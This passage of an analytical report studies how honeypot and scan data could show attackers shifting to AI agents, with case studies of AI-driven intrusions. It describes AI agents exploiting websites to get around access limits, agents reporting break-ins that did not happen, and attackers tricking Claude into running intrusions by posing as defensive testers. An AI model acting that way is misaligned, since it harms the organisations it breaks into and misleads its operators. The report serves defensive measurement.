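A lower bound above zero would show that some attackers use agents, but showing that attacks are shifting to agents requires comparing periods. Even sound monthly counts aren't enough, because attack traffic rises and falls for many reasons, and anyone who looks through enough charts will find one that jumped in autumn 2026, when agentic attack frameworks spread. The best protection against being misled by such a jump is to choose the measure, sensors and threshold before looking at the results.

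### Choosing the measure in advance

Total volume is an obvious but very weak measure, because ordinary variation can hide a large increase from agents. Suppose a group of honeypots records an average of 10 million sessions a month, with a standard deviation of 2 million. If the monthly totals follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the average, so an analyst might treat a total above 14 million as unusual. If agents added 4 million sessions to a month, a 40% increase, the total would exceed that threshold only half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding it requires about 5.7 million extra sessions.

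Roughly one in a million sessions on Palisade's honeypot may have come from an AI agent. If agent traffic grew 100,000-fold from that level, it would add only about 10% to total traffic.

A rare marker is far more sensitive. Suppose the same honeypots normally record some marker of agents twice a month, always as a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k in a month:

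P(k) = e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!

The probabilities for zero to six add up to 0.9955, so seven or more appear by chance in only 0.45% of months. If agents add seven marked sessions a month, the average rises to nine and the count reaches seven in 79% of months. An analyst can therefore detect seven agent sessions using the marker about as reliably as 5.7 million using the total. If only one agent session in ten shows the marker, the analyst needs 70 agent sessions, still far fewer than 5.7 million.

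The 0.45% chance of reaching seven by luck applies to one marker in one month. An analyst who follows 20 unrelated markers for a year makes 240 such checks and has a 66% chance of seeing at least one marker reach seven by luck. A chart showing only that marker would look striking but would not be evidence that attacks had shifted to AI agents.

What a rise would mean also depends on the marker. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes leaked "intent IDs", odd "zz" strings and more than 270 commands in an hour in break-ins assisted by ARTEX. The IDs could be an excellent marker of ARTEX, but ARTEX wasn't public before July 2026, so a count of them is bound to rise from zero once anybody uses it. That rise wouldn't show a general shift to AI agents, because ARTEX's users might have switched from another agent. A test for a general shift needs a marker that earlier agents would have shown too,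 such as fast adaptation to a written rejection.

The sensors and the detector have to stay the same throughout. An operator can check the detector by sending the same few test agents to the honeypots every month. If the honeypots flag fewer of them in November than in June, some of the change in the count of real attacking agents comes from the detector.

### How much traffic varies without AI

A weekly percentage rise in attack traffic can mean little when most of the traffic comes from one provider. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), an automated weekly report, tracks 25 networks known for tolerating abuse. In the week to 7 December 2026, events from these networks rose by 98% at one group of sensors, Honeylabs, and sessions rose by 27% at another, Sponge. One provider, Pfcloud, sent 99.5% of the events from these networks and 91% of the sessions. Four of its machines accounted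 for about three-quarters of the sessions.

Without Pfcloud, events fell by 92% and sessions by 14.5%. Like the rises, these falls were driven by individual providers. PROTON66 accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the lost events, and PROSPERO lost more sessions than the group as a whole. An analyst could accurately report a doubling or a steep fall for the same week, depending on which providers were included.

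Source counts can jump just as easily. The unverified Hong Kong addresses in GreyNoise's *Ghost Fleet* made up nearly half of all new scanning addresses that week, so they would have almost doubled the count on a chart of new sources.

This kind of clustering can make the Poisson calculation unreliable, because the calculation treats every marked session as a separate event. Suppose marked sessions average two a month but always come in batches of four from one operator. The average is then half a batch a month, and two batches are enough to pass seven sessions. A month has two or more batches 9% of the time, which is 20 times as often as the independent case would suggest. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) gives a likely example from late August, when attackers targeted several unrelated flaws on the same day, each from about the same number of addresses. If one operator's machines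 were working through a list, the simultaneous rises in attacks on those flaws would have a single cause. Counting estimated operators is safer than counting sessions, and when the grouping is doubtful, the analyst can estimate the variation from old logs instead of a formula.

The baseline also has to be long enough. If an average of two appearances a month comes from 24 in a year, the chance of seven or more in the next month rises from 0.45% to 0.8% once the calculation allows for uncertainty in the average. If it comes from only six in three months, the chance rises to 2.4%, so a limit of seven no longer meets a 1% standard.

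### Finding when the change began

Attackers may adopt agents gradually, so no single month need stand out. A change-point method adds up small excesses over time. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which manufacturers use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For a marker that normally appears twice a month, a suitable version is

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − 3)

Here x_t is the number of appearances in month t, and C starts at zero. The 3 lies between the normal average of two and the average of four that the analyst wants to detect. C tends to fall back toward zero in ordinary months and grows during a lasting rise.

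Suppose the monthly counts are 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 5. C stays at zero for four months, then rises to 1, 3 and 5. If the analyst has set the alarm at 5, it goes off in the seventh month, even though no month came near seven appearances. C was last zero in the fourth month, so the best guess is that the change began in the fifth.

If the monthly counts are independent, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 16 years. A rule that waits for a single month with seven appearances raises one about once in 18 years. But if the average doubles to four appearances a month, the CUSUM takes about five months to react and the single-month rule takes nine.

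Even the faster method would probably miss a doubling that began in September 2026 if the data stopped in early December. But a jump from two appearances a month to ten would show up almost at once. No alarm by December would therefore rule out a sudden, large increase in marked sessions, but not a steady doubling.

The volume test also improves with more months of data, but slowly. With two years of baseline and three months of new data, the rise needed to stand out falls from 40% to about 24% if the months are independent. Neighboring months are usually correlated, because a botnet that is busy in one month tends to be busy in the next. If that correlation is 0.5, the required rise is about 33%.

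### Comparing services that agents favor with others

A change point shows when activity changed but not why. A new botnet or a listing in a search engine could raise every series at once. To allow for such causes, the analyst can compare services that agents tend to attack with services they mostly leave alone, which economists call a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, if sessions at web administration panels rise by 50% while sessions at Telnet decoys rise by 20%, the extra rise at the panels is 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

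It works only if the two services normally rise and fall together. If each varies by a standard deviation s and their correlation is r, the difference between them varies by

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

With s at 20% and r at 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of about 9%, so an extra rise of 18% stands out. At r = 0.5, the comparison is no more sensitive than looking at the web panels alone. With no correlation, the extra rise must reach about 57% to stand out, so using the control makes the test less sensitive. The analyst should calculate r from the old logs before choosing a control service.

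The two lists of services must also be fixed in advance. One way to choose the services for the agent list is to run known agents against isolated decoys and record which services they try. Telnet is a natural control because Mirai and similar botnets dominate its traffic, but several controls are better than one because arrests or a new worm could change Telnet traffic for reasons unrelated to AI agents.

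Autumn 2026 is a difficult period for this comparison because the PHP2Shell flaws became public on 21 October, in the middle of ARTEX's spread. Attacks on web servers would have risen relative to Telnet that week even if no agent existed. The analyst could exclude attacks on flaws disclosed during the test period, but the test would then miss agents that concentrate on new flaws.

I would rather make the comparison inside one service. The operator sets up two versions of the same web decoy and assigns visitors to them at random. One version accepts a request immediately, while the other first rejects it and gives a reason the visitor must understand to continue. A new flaw or a search listing would bring visitors to both versions. If the second version's completion rate rises relative to the first's, a larger share of visitors is adapting. People adapt too, so the operator would still need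 a speed cutoff to distinguish them from agents.

The analyst can use old data to check how often the chosen comparison gives a false result, by repeating the whole calculation as if the change had happened in each of 24 earlier months in turn. If agents had no effect and the season was otherwise ordinary, the difference in autumn 2026 would be larger than all 24 earlier differences about once in 25 times by chance.

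### The frameworks' spread in 2026

Internet-wide scans can provide a series that counts the attackers' software instead of their traffic. CyberStrikeAI's code first appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 November 2025. An address that Amazon had linked to an AI-assisted attacker returned the name "CyberStrikeAI" when contacted. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a search for this response found 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026.

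ARTEX followed in July. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacks on South Korean financial institutions ran from late September to early October. It also reports that Microsoft linked ARTEX later in October to a large compromise of customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, and that India's computer emergency team warned financial and cryptocurrency companies on 4 November about a group that used ARTEX.

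ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were distributing ARTEX themselves. In November, the security company ThreatBook also discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies remained available.

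The published counts from this period look like one steep curve:

| Period in 2026 | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January–26 February | CyberStrikeAI addresses seen at any time (Team Cymru) | 21 |
| Early November | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console (Censys, cited by Poireault) | 1,465 |
| 23 November | Exposed instances of 15 frameworks on one day (Shadowserver) | About 4,200 |
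| Final week, to 24 November | ARTEX consoles online during the week (The Hacker News) | About 4,200 |
| 1 June–24 November | ARTEX consoles seen at any time (The Hacker News) | 8,427 |

The counts of 21 and 8,427 don't show a 400-fold rise, because they cover different software and different lengths of time. The two figures of 4,200 match only by coincidence. Shadowserver's figure is for one day, and about 70% of it, or roughly 2,900 consoles, was ARTEX. The other figure counts only ARTEX consoles, over a week in which about a thousand new ones appeared. Adding those to 2,900 gives around 4,000, so the two sources agree quite well about ARTEX.

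The length of the period affects the count because addresses appear and disappear. Of Team Cymru's 21, only 11 were still visible in the last four days of the study. By early November the long-running ARTEX count must already have reached about 5,000 or more, but Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, found 1,465 hosts. Many consoles had presumably gone offline by then, and the two scans may also differ in what they can find.

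The eight-day median for how long consoles last is probably too short, because most of the consoles behind it were still new at the end of the data. A brief follow-up makes attackers look too fast for the same reason. A console that first appeared after 25 October could not have reached 30 days before the data ended. Judging from the weekly numbers of newcomers, between a third and a half of the earlier consoles lasted that long.

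Daily totals can also jump without wider adoption. Shadowserver's count rose by about 500 between 22 and 23 November, and most of the increase came from one framework, PentestCode, whose count tripled to over 600. One person deploying hundreds of copies could cause that, and so could a change in how the scan recognizes PentestCode. Shadowserver is also still adding frameworks to its list, which will raise the total even if nobody installs more of them. In Censys's data, about 650 of the 1,465 hosts were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct.

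A trend is better measured within one dataset. New ARTEX consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the code's removal. These counts all come from the same crawl and are based on the same icon, so no reasonable amount of variation could explain the difference. CyberStrikeAI went from about a dozen addresses in late February to around 500 in mid-November, but that comparison is rougher because Team Cymru and Shadowserver may not have been equally good at finding them.

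The removal probably didn't start the surge, even though 7,596 of the 8,427 consoles appeared after it. The other 831 appeared earlier, and August's pace was so slow that nearly all of them must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October. That is more than 100 new consoles a week, which puts the change point for deployment in September, before the removal. News about the attacks in South Korea also came out in early October and may have drawn as many people to ARTEX as the removal did.

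### Why an exposed console is not an attack

These scans show that a program is installed and its owner left the console open to the internet, but not whether the owner has attacked anyone. Besides the researchers and red teams, many owners are probably just curious, since the English translation was gaining a new copy about every two minutes on 20 November.

Censys looked for signs of hostile use on the same machines. According to Poireault, 155 of the 1,465 hosts (10.6%) also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat. But that class includes other AI testing frameworks, such as CyberStrikeAI, which appeared on 70 of the hosts, so the 155 could include legitimate testers who were comparing tools. Thirty-two hosts had open folders of attack tools, including implants for keeping control of a victim's machine. These folders are better evidence of criminal use, although professional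 testers also use implants.

The number of attacks and the number of consoles could also change independently. If more operators hid their consoles behind firewalls, the console count would fall while the attacks continued. One console can run a large campaign while another runs none. Check Point's researchers found that ARTEX agents ran large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, but also failed and reported successes that hadn't happened. An operator's log could therefore list more victims than there were.

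There is independent evidence that agents took part in real intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) describes recent, highly automated intrusions in which attackers used agentic frameworks. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks for 2025, and the AI did some of the attack work in 13 (16%). For 2026 up to 17 November, it lists 177 attacks, and the AI did attack work in 79 (45%). More publicity about AI would raise the total, but it wouldn't by itself raise the share so much. However, investigators have become more interested in agents and may now look harder for them. I still think the rising share is good evidence that agents are doing more of the work in investigated attacks, but these are a small and unusual sample of all attacks.

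### Sensor data for autumn 2026

I know of no telescope or honeypot series covering September to December 2026 that shows a break attributable to agents. One may exist, since many operators keep their data private or publish it months later.

The closest public candidate is Shadowserver's dashboard, which tracks the addresses running ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI that reach its honeypots. Shadowserver began scanning for these frameworks only recently and could not label ARTEX servers before then, so the labeled series would start near zero even if such servers had been reaching the honeypots for months. It counted more than 80 addresses running the frameworks in two weeks of November, but has no earlier count to compare with.

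Another series also rises over the relevant weeks, but it counts addresses attacking AI services, and nothing in the figures shows that agents sent the traffic. Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) quotes the AI Honeypot Observatory, which recorded 2,304 of these addresses on 9–15 November. Focused Hunts reported 3,379 three weeks later, a rise of 47%. The later total includes 935 credential-harvesting probes, which scripts have carried out for years. Two weekly figures are also too few to show how much the series normally varies. The 25 networks in kevlar-agent's report produced a larger jump from one provider.

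The scans show a clear break in the number of installed frameworks, but the sensor evidence is too limited to show a break in attacks or to rule one out. If agents are still a tiny share of sessions, we should not expect total volume to reveal a break, however quickly their use is growing.

Honeypot operators who have stored their logs since 1 June, when the crawl that found the 8,427 consoles began, could run a much better test without waiting for new data. For each week, an operator could count the addresses that contacted the honeypots while hosting an ARTEX console, and compare them with similar rented addresses that had no console. If 3,000 consoles were online in a week when 2% of the ordinary addresses reached the honeypots, about 60 console addresses would be expected to reach them too, and a count of 200 would be hard to explain without the framework.

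The operator would then check the sessions from both groups for the marker chosen beforehand. If framework addresses contacted the honeypots more often than their neighbors but showed the marker no more often, their owners might be running ordinary scanners from the same machines. If framework addresses produced marked sessions more often, and the difference began in September and grew with the number of consoles, this would be the first sensor evidence that attacks had shifted to AI agents as the software spread.

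## Checking the sensors against known AI-driven attacks

If sensor data contain no clear break, either few AI agents are attacking or the sensors miss most of the ones that are. To test the second explanation, an analyst can take attacks that other records attribute to AI agents and work out at which stage, if any, a telescope or honeypot could have recorded each one.

Recording an attack isn't enough. Something in the recording also has to distinguish the agent from a script, so

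share of AI-driven campaigns found = share recorded × share of recorded campaigns recognized as AI

If sensors record 40% of AI-driven campaigns and analysts recognize AI in a quarter of those, the analysts identify 10% of all the campaigns. Checking only whether the attackers' addresses appeared in the logs would give 40%.

The five cases below differ most in how the attackers found their targets, which largely determines whether they would ever contact a sensor.

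### Targets chosen by name

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how human operators gave groups of Claude Code agents a target and left them to explore its systems, write exploits, try stolen passwords and sort the data they obtained. The operators had convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

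In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the victim's internal services, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit.

No telescope, however large, would have recorded this campaign, because the agents scanned only the organizations that the operators had chosen. Honeypots outside those organizations would have missed it too.

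A decoy inside a victim's network had a better chance of recording the attack. Once inside, Claude mapped services across several ranges of internal addresses and tried stolen credentials on one system after another, and a search like that tends to reach decoys. But this could only happen in networks the agents had already broken into. If one organization in 20 runs internal decoys and the group broke into four, the chance that at least one of the four had decoys is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Any recording would also have been in the victim's private logs, where nobody counting attacks across the internet would find it.

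Anthropic cites the attack's speed, which peaked at several operations per second, as proof that a model was acting autonomously. A victim who saw only the speed could not have ruled out a script, but Anthropic could because it had the model's side of the exchange.

The agents that the research nonprofit Transluce traced on urlquery.net also went to particular websites, but apparently nobody had told them to attack anything. Urlquery.net is a security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and publishes a record of the visit. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents seem to have been looking up data for ordinary research tasks and using the service to get around limits on their internet access.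 The evidence is stronger from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to fetch them.

Three times in May and June, agents that couldn't get the data by normal means tried to exploit the website that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on the last two to a swarm of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded, though they can't rule out success through private scans or other routes. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

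These agents had no reason to contact an unused address or a decoy, since neither had the data they were looking for. Even the targets' own logs would have contained only a few odd requests from urlquery.net's machines. The public archive happened to record the attempts, as a sensor would. The attempts fit the narrow definition of an AI-driven attack because agents chose the steps, but no human attacker was behind them, so we can learn little from them about how much AI helps attackers.

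### Targets taken from a list

PaperCut makes software that organizations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about its self-hosted products, and four days later an operator who probably speaks Russian put AI agents to work on two flaws in them. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and the software |
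| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare patched and unpatched versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts and breaks into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in of the campaign |

The campaign compromised at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. The operator gained administrator rights over the whole network in only 12 organizations. The campaign used OpenAI's Codex as the harness with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

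GreyNoise reports that the operator built target lists with Netlas.io, a service that scans the internet and sells searchable results. But Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which examined files on the operator's server, found that the data labeled Netlas added only 26 new addresses to a main list of 4,107. The files don't show where the main list came from.

If that list of addresses came from search engines, a telescope would have recorded nothing, whereas 4,107 addresses picked at random would have included about ten at the San Diego telescope. If the operator compiled the list by scanning the internet, telescopes would have recorded the scan but nothing to connect it with AI.

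A honeypot that imitated PaperCut and appeared on one of the lists would have recorded much more. According to Blackpoint Cyber, the operator's tools first requested a page to check that PaperCut was running, then tried the exploit. The tools could handle 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds, so a honeypot on which the exploit failed might have received many visits.

The decoy's country would have mattered too. The operator told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and Turkey. The instruction didn't fully work, since GreyNoise counted 20 victim servers in eight of those countries, but a decoy in one of the 28 would still have been less likely to be visited.

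It is less clear that anyone would have recognized the visitor as an AI agent. GreyNoise writes that the operator used hundreds of AI agents to compromise the servers. Blackpoint Cyber says that ordinary automation worked through the targets, while the AI studied failures, changed the code and chose which targets to retry. The company also found no evidence that a model had picked and compromised hundreds of targets without human involvement. If Blackpoint Cyber is right, any single visit to a decoy would have looked like a script.

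Comparing repeat visits to the same decoy would have given better evidence of AI. The operator's files from 1 September list 291 failed targets by cause, and later runs treated each group differently. For example, some servers accepted only encrypted connections, so a revised tool detected this automatically and finished eight more targets. If a decoy had failed in an unusual way and received a new attempt suited to that failure a few hours later, it would have recorded the attacker adapting. A skilled programmer can adapt too, but would struggle to do so for hundreds of targets in a day.

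GreyNoise's sensors had recorded this operator earlier. The company had tracked one of the campaign's two addresses since early July because of attacks on products from Palo Alto, Ubiquiti, Citrix and others, which gave about eight weeks' warning that the address was hostile. The evidence of AI came from the operator's side and includes details that no target could have recorded, such as the moment when the software prompted the operator for permission to continue.

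Other campaigns are easy to record but hard to recognize as AI-driven. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that relied on React2Shell, the flaw that Singh and colleagues tracked with small reactive telescopes. The operation appeared able to scan millions of targets, and its logs indicated more than 900 compromises. A scan of a million random addresses would reach the San Diego telescope about 2,500 times, and a reactive telescope could record the exploit itself. But an exploit from a mass scanner looks much the same whether or not AI helped run the operation. The investigators learned of the AI's role from more than 13,000 files on an exposed server.

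### Ways in that need no scan

Wiz is tracking a dozen campaigns, including one it calls ARTEX-Harvester. McCarthy and Ramati report that between late October and mid-November 2026, its operator tried stolen credentials, sign-up and password-reset pages, login providers and openly readable storage at more than a dozen organizations. In one successful attack, the operator used stolen credentials to access a company's private code, then moved through the company's automated build system into its cloud and copied more secrets there.

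A stolen password gives direct access to its owner's account, so the operator didn't need to scan addresses. A telescope would not have recorded the activity, and neither would a honeypot that the stolen credentials didn't open. Wiz detected it with monitoring software inside its customer's cloud.

The operator attacked through proxies, using over 220 addresses against one target. Other people use the same proxy services, so even if a sensor had recorded an attack from one of those addresses, the address alone wouldn't have shown that the attack came from this campaign.

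The agents' labels and running task counter make the evidence for AI fairly strong. Somebody could fake the labels, but an attacker would gain little from it.

Other AI-driven attacks have also started with logins. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reviews seven incidents and names exposed identity systems and logins as the common way in. In one incident in July 2026, nearly autonomous agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan and compromised 85 accounts in about four days.

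Decoy credentials are the natural sensor for this kind of attack. An operator can leave a working key to an empty cloud account in a place where thieves look for keys, then log what they do with it. An attacker's choices after login are more useful than a scan for identifying an AI agent.

ARTEX attacks also began before other data could reveal them. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) cites an FBI notice that dates ARTEX campaigns in ten industries back to at least August 2026. Exposed consoles were still rare then, and Shadowserver wasn't yet labeling ARTEX servers.

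GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain't one* describes how GT13, the intruder with 99 addresses, targeted Check Point's management servers, which organizations use to control their firewalls. It links the campaign to 22 organizations. GreyNoise couldn't determine how GT13 got in, so nobody can say whether a telescope would have recorded the first stage. A honeypot running the real management software might have recorded the commands.

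GreyNoise believes that GT13 used AI but hasn't shown it. If GT13 typed everything by hand, a sensor that didn't identify it as an agent was correct. An analyst should therefore report the result of the check with and without GT13.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Source of the evidence | How the attacker found targets | Passive telescope | Reactive telescope | Honeypot | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
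| GTG-1002 | The model provider's records | People chose them | Nothing | Nothing | Only a decoy inside a victim's network | Very strong |
| PaperCut | The operator's files, a responder and sensors | Merged lists, partly from a search engine | Nothing, unless the operator ran a scan to build the lists | First request, if listed | Repeated attempts, if listed as PaperCut | Strong for the campaign, weaker for each visit |
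| ARTEX-Harvester | Monitoring inside customers' clouds | Unknown; stolen credentials opened some | Nothing | Nothing | Only planted credentials or decoys inside the cloud | Fairly strong |
| GT13 | A sensor company's investigation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly the commands, on real management software | Suspected |
| Urlquery.net agents | A public archive of scans | They held data the agents wanted | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Strong for two attempts, moderate for the third |

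Of the five cases, only PaperCut was clearly one that sensors on the open internet could have recorded. One case in five gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the share of campaigns that sensors could record, but that interval assumes a random sample of AI-driven attacks, which these cases are not. GreyNoise, which published two of them, runs a large network of sensors, so campaigns that sensors can record are probably overrepresented. The check is more useful for finding the kinds of attack that sensors miss than for estimating how many attacks they miss.

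The PaperCut case, however, accounts for about 85% of the organizations in the five cases, if we count every reported target as a victim where the number of victims is unclear. A good network of listed decoys could therefore record the attackers behind most victims while missing most campaigns. It would do worst on targeted espionage, where a few intrusions can matter more than hundreds of compromised print servers.

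### What model providers miss

Model providers have the best evidence of what the AI did, because they can read its instructions and the actions it took. But each provider can see only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledges in its account of GTG-1002. The PaperCut operator used OpenAI's harness with a DeepSeek model, so OpenAI's model logs would not have recorded the attack.

Attackers also split their work between providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a server that held records of work with both Claude and the Chinese model Qwen. Each provider would have received only part of the operation, and that part might have looked harmless.

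Some AI-driven attacks don't involve a model provider, so no provider has a record of them. The recent ARTEX campaigns relied on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Vehent points out that banning accounts doesn't stop attackers who run such models themselves. Providers' records can therefore show a fall in AI-driven attacks while the total is rising. Suppose there are 100 AI-driven campaigns one year and 80 of them use commercial models. If the total doubles to 200 the next year but only 60 use commercial models, the number in the providers' combined records falls by 25%.

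A provider's numbers also depend on how well it detects misuse. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators flagged them. Better safeguards would increase the number of bans even if misuse stayed constant. One campaign can also use several accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

Case studies are even less suitable for counting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a passage quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, the company calls them "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found and says they aren't typical misuse. They show what some attackers can do with Claude but not how often attackers do it.

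### What incident responders miss

Incident responders examine the victim's machines, so they can find an attack regardless of which model the attacker used. But they see only victims who noticed something and hired them, or who already paid for monitoring. In the PaperCut campaign, 204 of the 440 compromised servers belonged to educational institutions, many of which probably have no responder on contract. Blackpoint Cyber started from a single PaperCut server under attack and learned the scale of the campaign only because the operator had left a directory open to the internet.

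Responders can also run out of staff. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's response team tripled and that demand was overwhelming the industry. Once every team is busy, attacks could double without changing the number of completed investigations. Requests for help are a better measure of attacks, although publicity about AI attacks may also prompt more companies to call.

Companies with several kinds of records can offset some of these gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on incident response by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, on Gemini and on its own research. Its third-quarter report also used detections from Google's platform defenses, according to CyberInsider. That report describes a criminal who used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Combining sources gives a fuller account of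 each campaign, but readers can't calculate a rate unless the report also includes the number of campaigns examined in each source.

### What leaked operator logs miss

Files from an attacker's server are often the most complete record of an attack, because they can include the instructions, the target lists and the failures. Unit 42 obtained such files about an agent that looked for its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) adds that the agent worked from a single human prompt. The agent gave up on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, partly because it found only 84 live installations, and then compared ten product families to find one with more.

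A honeypot could not have recorded that decision. The log also suggests that agents may skip rare products, so a honeypot operator who wants to attract them should imitate widely used software with a recent public exploit.

A sample of exposed files is biased towards careless operators. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were publicly reachable, and its analysts studied attacks from inside operators' consoles. McCarthy and Ramati explain that ARTEX's console was open to the internet by default. The sample therefore consists mostly of operators who left the default setting alone. If they are also less careful in their attacks, the logs will make AI agents look noisier than they are.

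This check can overstate how well the sensors detect attacks if operators careless enough to leave a server open are also more likely to attack decoys. Careful operators would then be missing from both the leaked files and the honeypot data, so the check wouldn't show that the sensors had missed them.

Like ARTEX's agents, Claude often overstated its findings when GTG-1002 used it, and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. Each break-in recorded in an agent's log therefore needs confirmation from the victim or from independent traffic records.

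### Matching known attackers to stored sensor logs

The five cases mostly show what sensors could have recorded, but operators who kept their logs can check what their own sensors did record. GreyNoise published both addresses from the PaperCut campaign, so anyone with honeypot logs from the summer of 2026 can search for them. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 lists no attacker addresses, so outsiders can't run the same search for that campaign.

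A provider could run a more informative check using the target addresses in its own logs. Suppose its banned accounts attacked 20,000 addresses, and ten of those were honeypots whose operators have agreed to help. One in every 2,000 targets was then a participating honeypot. If the operators had independently flagged four of the ten sessions as AI, their detectors' estimated sensitivity would be about 40%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 74% if the sessions were independent.

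This would measure both parts of the formula on real attackers, at least for one provider's models. The main obstacle is that providers would have to share sensitive data with honeypot operators. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would share signs of attacks by agents. Such an exchange could hold the honeypots' addresses and return only the number of matches, so neither side would have to reveal its full list to the other.

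## Turning sensor data into forecasts of offensive uplift

Even a honeypot with known error rates only counts attempts, and several steps separate a count of attempts from an estimate of offensive uplift.

### From capability to harm

First a model has to be capable of attacking. Attackers then have to adopt it, aim it at targets, break in and do damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* expresses the later steps as a product of four factors:

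expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Offensive uplift compares this product in a world with AI to the same product in a world without AI. AI capability and adoption affect harm by changing the four factors. For example, a better model may raise the probability of success, but only for attackers who use it.

| Link | Most useful sensor measure | What it leaves open |
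|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether agents break into realistic decoys | What the best models could do, since attackers may use weaker ones |
| Adoption | Addresses that run an attack framework and also reach honeypots | Operators who hide their consoles |
| Attempts | Marked sessions and estimated operators per decoy | Attacks on targets that people choose by name |
| Success | Break-ins at high-interaction honeypots | Success against networks that somebody defends |
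| Harm | None | All of it, so the data must come from victims |

Sensors are most useful in the middle of the chain, and even there they usually record only the start of an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all work. If each works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, about four times as often. A honeypot that records only the first step would show its success rate rising by just a third.

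### When AI attempts and uplift diverge

If 1,000 attackers each use scripts to try 100 targets a year and break into 1% of them, there are 1,000 break-ins. If 300 of the attackers switch to agents the next year, and the agents try as many targets and succeed equally often, AI-driven attempts rise from zero to 30,000. But there are still 1,000 break-ins, so the uplift is zero.

If the agents instead let those 300 attackers try three times as many targets, there would be 1,600 break-ins. A count of agent sessions would rise from zero in both cases. The total number of attempts would differ, but ordinary variation in real traffic could easily hide the difference. Following individual operators is more promising. If an operator's scripted attacks stop when its agent sessions begin, and its weekly number of targets stays the same, that operator has probably just changed tools.

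Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described something between the two cases. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses and the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, which sounds like substitution. But it also says the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, so the same techniques may now reach more victims.

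Uplift can also be large when sensors record hardly any attempts. Suppose a state-backed group attacks 30 organizations a year, about as many as GTG-1002 did, and AI raises the number it breaches from two to eight. If each breach costs the victim $50 million, the extra harm is $300 million. A thousand break-ins at small companies, at $50,000 each, would do a sixth as much damage. Yet honeypots could record thousands of attempts from the campaign against small companies and none from the state-backed group.

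### How far one observation should move a forecast

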